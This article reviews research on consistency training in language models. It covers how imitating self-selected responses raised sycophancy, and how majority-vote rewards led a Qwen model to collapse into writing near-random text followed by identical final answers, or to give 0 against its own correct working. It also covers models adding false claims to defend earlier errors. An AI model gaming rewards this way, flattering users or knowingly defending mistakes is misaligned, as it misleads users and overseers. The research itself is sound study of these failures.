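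Suppose half of a model's responses get a high score and half get a low one, and that 60% of the high-scoring responses are sycophantic but only 20% of the low-scoring ones are. A random response is sycophantic 40% of the time. The highest-scoring of three random responses has a high score unless all three are low, which happens one time in eight. It is therefore sycophantic 0.875 × 60% + 0.125 × 20% = 55% of the time. Training on responses selected this way would make the model more sycophantic.

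When Africa and Mani measured η, it usually varied by less than 10 percentage points across scores. Choosing among responses should therefore make little difference, and in a test on reward hacking, using a single response worked about as well as choosing the best of 16. So they think a shift in the training text explains more than the choice of responses does. The model's new responses as a whole differ from what it would usually produce, and imitating them moves it away from its earlier fine-tuning.

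To test this, Africa and Mani had models imitate their most probable response to each prompt, without choosing or revising. This reduced reward hacking in 70% of 20 runs and emergent misalignment in 80%, so ordinary fine-tuning on a model's own text may explain much of those improvements. It lowered sycophancy by only 0.7 points on average, while the five imitation methods in the table raised it by about 4 points. They conclude that choosing or revising responses does affect sycophancy.

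That conclusion doesn't fit well with the theorem, because η was also nearly flat for sycophancy. Of the five methods, self-refinement and self-rewarding increased sycophancy the most on average, and neither chose among several responses. In direct comparisons, only multi-view consistency raised sycophancy significantly more than simple imitation did (p = 0.042). The cause of the increase is still unclear.

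The increase in sycophancy may not have much to do with rewarding agreement. When Africa and Mani chose responses using a separate reward model, a program trained to score responses, sycophancy increased in 18 of 20 runs, though only by 1.5 points on average. Developers commonly choose training data this way without calling it consistency training.

Africa and Mani suggest that training for consistency strengthens faults that are already stable and weakens those that vary. Sycophantic responses mostly followed one template of validation and praise, while reward hacking took many forms. As evidence, they report that responses from an 8-billion- and a 70-billion-parameter model differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. This evidence is indirect because it compares two models rather than one model's responses to reworded prompts. If larger models hack more systematically,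 the idea could also explain why reward hacking increased in all ten runs with the 70-billion-parameter models, but ten runs with one seed are too few to establish that.

### What this means for ordinary models

These experiments do not show that consistency training makes ordinary models sycophantic. The models already agreed with wrong answers 78% of the time on average before the training. Most of the increase also came from models that had not been through instruction tuning, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and fell by 0.2 points in the instruction-tuned version. Irpan and colleagues worked with ordinary assistants and mostly found less sycophancy after training.

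Africa and Mani explain why their results differ from Irpan and colleagues' by pointing out that a sycophantic model's answers to neutral prompts are often sycophantic too, so imitating them reinforces the sycophancy. This makes sense in general but is puzzling for Africa and Mani's own maths problems. The neutral prompt in their example only asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, which gives the model nothing to agree with.

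They advise developers to deal with sycophancy before consistency training and to test for misbehaviour again afterwards. The advice seems sensible even though the causes are uncertain, especially for anyone who plans to train a base model this way before instruction tuning.

### Rewarding the majority answer

A developer can also sample many answers to a question and reward those that match the most common one:

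$$r(y) = \mathbb{1}\left[\text{answer}(y) = \text{majority answer}\right]$$

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, did this with a 7-billion-parameter maths model from the Qwen family, sampling 32 solutions to each problem. At its best, the model was about twice as accurate on new competition problems as before training. With two of the three training sets, it did about as well as a model trained on the true answers.

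On the third, harder set, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while a model trained on correct answers kept improving. When accuracy collapsed, the reward jumped, and the model had started to write nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every problem. Shafayat and colleagues point out that this solves the task they had set perfectly, because identical answers always match the majority.

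*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives a stranger example, from a smaller Qwen model trained on science problems. The model correctly calculated that a sugar solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, and in another problem it derived the right formula for the maximum speed of a wheel. It then gave 0 as the final answer to both and earned full reward, because its other attempts at each problem had also ended in 0. The reward compared only final answers, so the model learned to make them agree even though they contradicted its own reasoning.

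A majority can also be wrong without any such collapse, and taking more samples doesn't help. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses the case where a question has two possible answers. If the model is right with probability ρ and takes m samples, the probability U that the majority is wrong satisfies

$$\rho \ge \tfrac{1}{2} + \gamma \;\Rightarrow\; U \le e^{-2m\gamma^2}, \qquad \rho \le \tfrac{1}{2} - \gamma \;\Rightarrow\; U \ge 1 - e^{-2m\gamma^2}$$

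A majority vote over 200 samples picks the wrong answer at most 1.8% of the time if the model is right 60% of the time, but at least 98.2% of the time if the model is right 40% of the time. The same threshold of one half determines whether flipping one of two contradictory answers improves accuracy. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that training with a reward for agreement moves the probability of the model's most likely answer toward 1, whether or not that answer is right.

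Even so, the method often works well. *CoRE* (2026) reports that training on the most common answers to the test questions, without labels, raised accuracy by an average of 20.4 points across 42 combinations of models and tests. One reason is that wrong answers often differ from one another. Suppose that of ten samples, one is right, two share a wrong answer, and the other seven each give a different wrong answer. The most common answer is wrong, but those seven still get no reward, just as they would with an answer key. The damage is greater if six of the ten samples share a mistake.

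Most of these experiments used maths problems, where a mistake can lead to almost any number. Wrong answers about the world may match each other more often, because many people share the same misconceptions and models learn from what they write. The gains in maths may therefore be a poor guide to how majority rewards would affect factual claims.

Several research groups have tried to prevent the collapse. Shafayat and colleagues recommend stopping training early, using a small set of problems with known answers to decide when. *Co-rewarding* (2025) also uses agreement across rephrased questions. With this method, accuracy stayed stable on three Qwen models whose accuracy fell sharply under plain majority rewards. A model that answered 0 to everything would still give matching answers to rephrased questions, so rephrasing probably makes the shortcut harder to find but doesn't rule it out.

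Other work tries to detect when the right answer disappears from the model's samples, after which voting can't recover it. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticizes earlier methods for treating wrong majority labels as a fixed problem, when the problem can get worse as training continues. A survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), concludes that such safeguards help but that the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

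Rising agreement is therefore a poor sign of progress. In *From the Inside Out* (2026), majority rewards raised the majority's share of the samples much faster than training on true answers did, with no matching gain in accuracy. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) tries to explain why majority rewards can still work like verified ones, but describes the conditions for success as unsettled. It also notes that some reported gains may come from test problems that leaked into earlier training data.

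### Defending an earlier error

Models can also be too consistent within a single conversation. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 questions that the models often got wrong. After giving a wrong answer, the models supported it with further false claims. When the researchers asked about those claims separately, ChatGPT recognized 67% of its mistakes and GPT-4 recognized 87%. The models could reject many of the claims on their own, but made them to fit their earlier answers.

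*Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) offers an explanation based on word associations. A model's next words depend partly on the words before them, so a false statement in the conversation makes related false statements more likely. This may also be how Macaw's mistake about the poodle spread.

Newer evidence comes from long answers by Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) compared how often a claim was unsupported when the claim before it was also unsupported and when it was supported:

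$$RR = \frac{P(\text{unsupported} \mid \text{previous claim unsupported})}{P(\text{unsupported} \mid \text{previous claim supported})}$$

This ratio rose from 1.28 to 2.85 as the models got larger. Some of the effect must reflect the topic, since a model that knows nothing about a subject will make many errors in a row. Among answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims, the ratio rose from 1.08 to 1.71. A ratio of 1.71 means that if 10% of claims after a supported claim are unsupported, about 17% of those after an unsupported claim will be.

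This doesn't show that the first error causes the second. A model may know a person's career but not their childhood, and its errors would then cluster in the sentences about childhood. A higher ratio also doesn't mean that larger models make more errors overall, since the ratio could rise because they make fewer errors after a supported claim.

Training a model to hold its position under pressure might make this problem worse. The evidence from Chua and colleagues is limited but mildly encouraging. Their "Are you sure?" test used only questions that the model had first answered correctly, so a model that never changed its answer would have scored perfectly. The drop from 50% to 17% therefore doesn't show whether the model had also become less willing to correct a wrong answer.

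Another of their tests comes closer. They inserted a wrong answer into the model's side of the conversation, said clearly that it might be wrong, and asked the model to explain its reasoning. Training reduced the model's extra tendency to settle on that answer from 33% to 25%, so the model became slightly more willing to abandon an error that appeared to be its own. But the training had taught the model to reason as it would have without the hint. It hadn't rewarded the model for agreeing with its earlier statements.

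A reward for agreement within a conversation could discourage a model from correcting itself. If a model says that a poodle is not a mammal and later says that it is, a simple consistency score would penalize the correction because the two statements contradict each other. Developers using such a reward would need to exempt cases where the model openly withdraws its first answer.
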